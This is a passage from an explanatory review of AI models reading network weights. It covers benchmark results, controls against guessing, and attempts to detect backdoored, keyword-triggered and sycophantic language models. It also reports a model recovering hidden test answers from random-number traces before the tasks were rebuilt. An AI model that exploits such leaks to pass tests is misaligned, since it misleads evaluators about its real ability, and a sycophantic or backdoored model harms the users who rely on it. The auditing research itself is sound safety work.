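To see why, suppose a photograph of breed A produces the features (1, 0). Breed A has weights (4, 0), its partner has (0, 4), and an unrelated breed has (3, 1). The original scores are 4, 0 and 3, so A wins. Averaging the pair's weights gives (2, 2), which scores only 2, so the photograph goes to the unrelated breed. Taking the larger weight at each position gives (4, 4), which scores 4. This rule passed on eight of the ten networks. It works because the features are never negative, so a larger weight can't reduce the pair's score.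 When the researchers added that fact to the task, GPT-6 Astra found the rule on its own and passed on eight of the ten.

Running the network might have exposed some of these errors. On instances that depended on unseen data, GPT-6 Astra failed 41% of the time when it never ran the network and 20% of the time when it did. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap may have other causes, but it supports testing a reading even when the answer seems clear from the weights.

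Naming outputs was difficult here too. GPT-6 Astra had to work out which output stood for which breed in a classifier of 12 breeds with shuffled outputs. When given three of the names or none, it passed only 2 of 12 instances. It matched breeds to outputs by the similarity of their weights, and swapping one pair of similar breeds was enough to fail an instance.

### A newer model and the scoring

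Some of these failures have already disappeared with a newer model. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani chose ten tasks, took the three instances of each on which GPT-6 Astra had done worst, and gave them to seven other models. GPT-6 Astra had passed 43% of these 30 instances. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 97%, or all but one. On the 15 instances that used unseen photographs, the number passed rose from 1 to 14. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 76%, and none of the three open-weight models passed more than 20%.

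The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement because it uses GPT-6 Astra's worst results, which partly reflect bad luck. The model would probably have done better on a second attempt. It had passed 59% of all scored instances of the same ten tasks, and 97% is still a large improvement on that. GPT-6 Astra's failures therefore show where mistakes are likely, but they don't set a fixed limit on what can be read from weights.

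The overall pass rate of 83% also depends on counting a failure only if someone has shown that an allowed method can solve that instance. Counting the other 149 failures would lower the rate to 76%. The researchers made tasks harder until the model began to fail, so the percentage describes this collection of tasks and not weight-reading in general. Six of the 56 task families could also belong to a different row of the table. Moving all six would change the results to 580 of 580, 157 of 159 and 481 of 722, but the pattern would stay the same. Language models helped to write the tasks and did most of the auditing.

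Results on a smaller benchmark are broadly similar. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several models on 42 tasks, with target networks of up to seven billion parameters. The best models could read small networks and write working controllers. They couldn't yet repair language models, compress them without data, or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

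Auditors would most like to use weight-reading to find behaviour that tests have missed. Goworek and colleagues tried this with pairs of 190-million-parameter language models. One model in each pair was clean, and the other had learned to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. GPT-6 Astra could read the files but not run code.

The language model picked the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoning took place throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came afterwards, which guessing could easily produce. In another test, it identified which of two small add-ons to a model was malicious in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the keyword or described what the poisoned models did. In the 10 runs with poisoning throughout training, it detected a real difference between the two models, some rare tokens, but mistook these for the trigger. They were probably traces of the gibberish.

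Such a comparison also requires a clean model. When Goworek and colleagues paired a harmless add-on with one that had a hidden trigger, GPT-6 Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases under one setting and 17 of 32 under another, no better than chance.

Kundu trained three pairs of 270-million-parameter language models. In each pair, one model answers honestly and the other is sycophantic, repeating the user's suggestion. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the sycophantic model from the weights in 6 of 6 runs, whereas GPT-6 Astra had failed in all 4 attempts in the original experiment. Claude found that some late attention heads in the sycophantic model copied answer labels such as "A" or "B" more strongly than those in the honest model.

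The two studies used different models and different information. Kundu supplied the embedding matrix and vocabulary, which made the copying easy to calculate, and half of his training questions had answer labels to copy. The six runs covered only three pairs, and someone guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The heads that Claude named failed Kundu's check for much higher attention to the user's suggestion, although that check doesn't test copying directly.

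A language model can also be trained specifically to read weights. *Weight Oracles* describes a three-billion-parameter model that learned to read one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When it had to simulate a feed-forward layer in a single pass, its accuracy did not rise above 45%. A classifier that ignored that layer's weights did equally well, because a residual connection also carries the layer's input past it. The researchers then split each forward pass into five matrix multiplications for the language model and left the remaining operations to ordinary code. This raised accuracy to 99% on networks the model had not seen. Running the target network gives its output directly, so the result matters mainly as evidence that a language model can extract usable numbers from weights.

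For auditing, a separate version learned to answer questions about harmless defects, such as dead units, without ever seeing a network with a backdoor. It scored an AUROC of 0.93 at distinguishing clean networks from those with one standard kind of backdoor, and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds, including some designed to be hard to detect. The score on the mixture fell to 0.73 when training started from the version that could simulate networks, so the ability to follow the computation didn't help overall.

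At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, an auditor who checked 10,000 would get 94 correct warnings and 1,980 false ones, so fewer than one warning in twenty would be correct. The score could help auditors choose networks for closer inspection, but they couldn't tell from a warning what the network does or which input triggers the backdoor.

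### Controls against guessing

A correct answer is evidence that the model read the weights only if a reader who ignored them would probably have got it wrong. The easiest way to check is to repeat the question with shuffled weights. In the Alan Turing Institute's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for 7 of 8 shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Someone who tested it only on a Pac-Man network would have thought it was successful. Claude still answered "CIFAR-10" for Ahmed's shuffled classifier, although its confidence fell to 45%.

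Shuffling all of a network's weights is a crude test because it removes the simplest clues along with the subtle ones. An analyst who suspects that the language model relies on the first layer can shuffle only the later layers. If the language model's answer and explanation don't change, it probably didn't use those layers.

The analyst can test whether the names come from the weights by renumbering the outputs, along with their weights and biases, and checking whether each name moves with its output. Reordering the hidden units is a much less useful test, because some quantities, such as the total size of the weights from an input, don't depend on the order of those units. Kundu tried it and found it almost trivial for Claude to pass.

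Unfamiliar tasks are hard to design because a language model may guess the task from the network's shape. Kundu trained networks on four standard control problems and added unused inputs and outputs so that all four had the same shape. That shape happened to match one of the four problems, a lunar-landing game, and Claude named that game in 26 of 28 attempts. With another shape, 21 of 28 answers named a different benchmark that happened to match it. The other seven answers mentioned padding or unused inputs, and all seven were right. A new task should have a shape that doesn't match a well-known one, and the grader should count how often the model gives the same answer for other networks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks.

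Giving a language model untrained networks tests whether it will invent a purpose for them. The prompt must allow "untrained" as an answer and use the same wording for every network. Claude Opus 5.5 passed this test on all ten of Kundu's untrained networks. It often recognised them from the standard ranges that software uses for random starting weights, so passing is weak evidence of how well it reads a trained network.

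All these controls need several runs, since a single success may be luck. Willison reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, could also name a game from the weights. In 132 attempts at the Alan Turing Institute, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 15% on shuffled weights. The model extracts some information from the weights, but any single answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

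The files can also leak the answer. In early versions of some WEBench tasks, GPT-6 Astra recovered hidden answers from traces of the random-number generator that had produced the starting weights. The researchers removed those results and rebuilt the tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score on naming shuffled outputs then fell from four out of five to zero.
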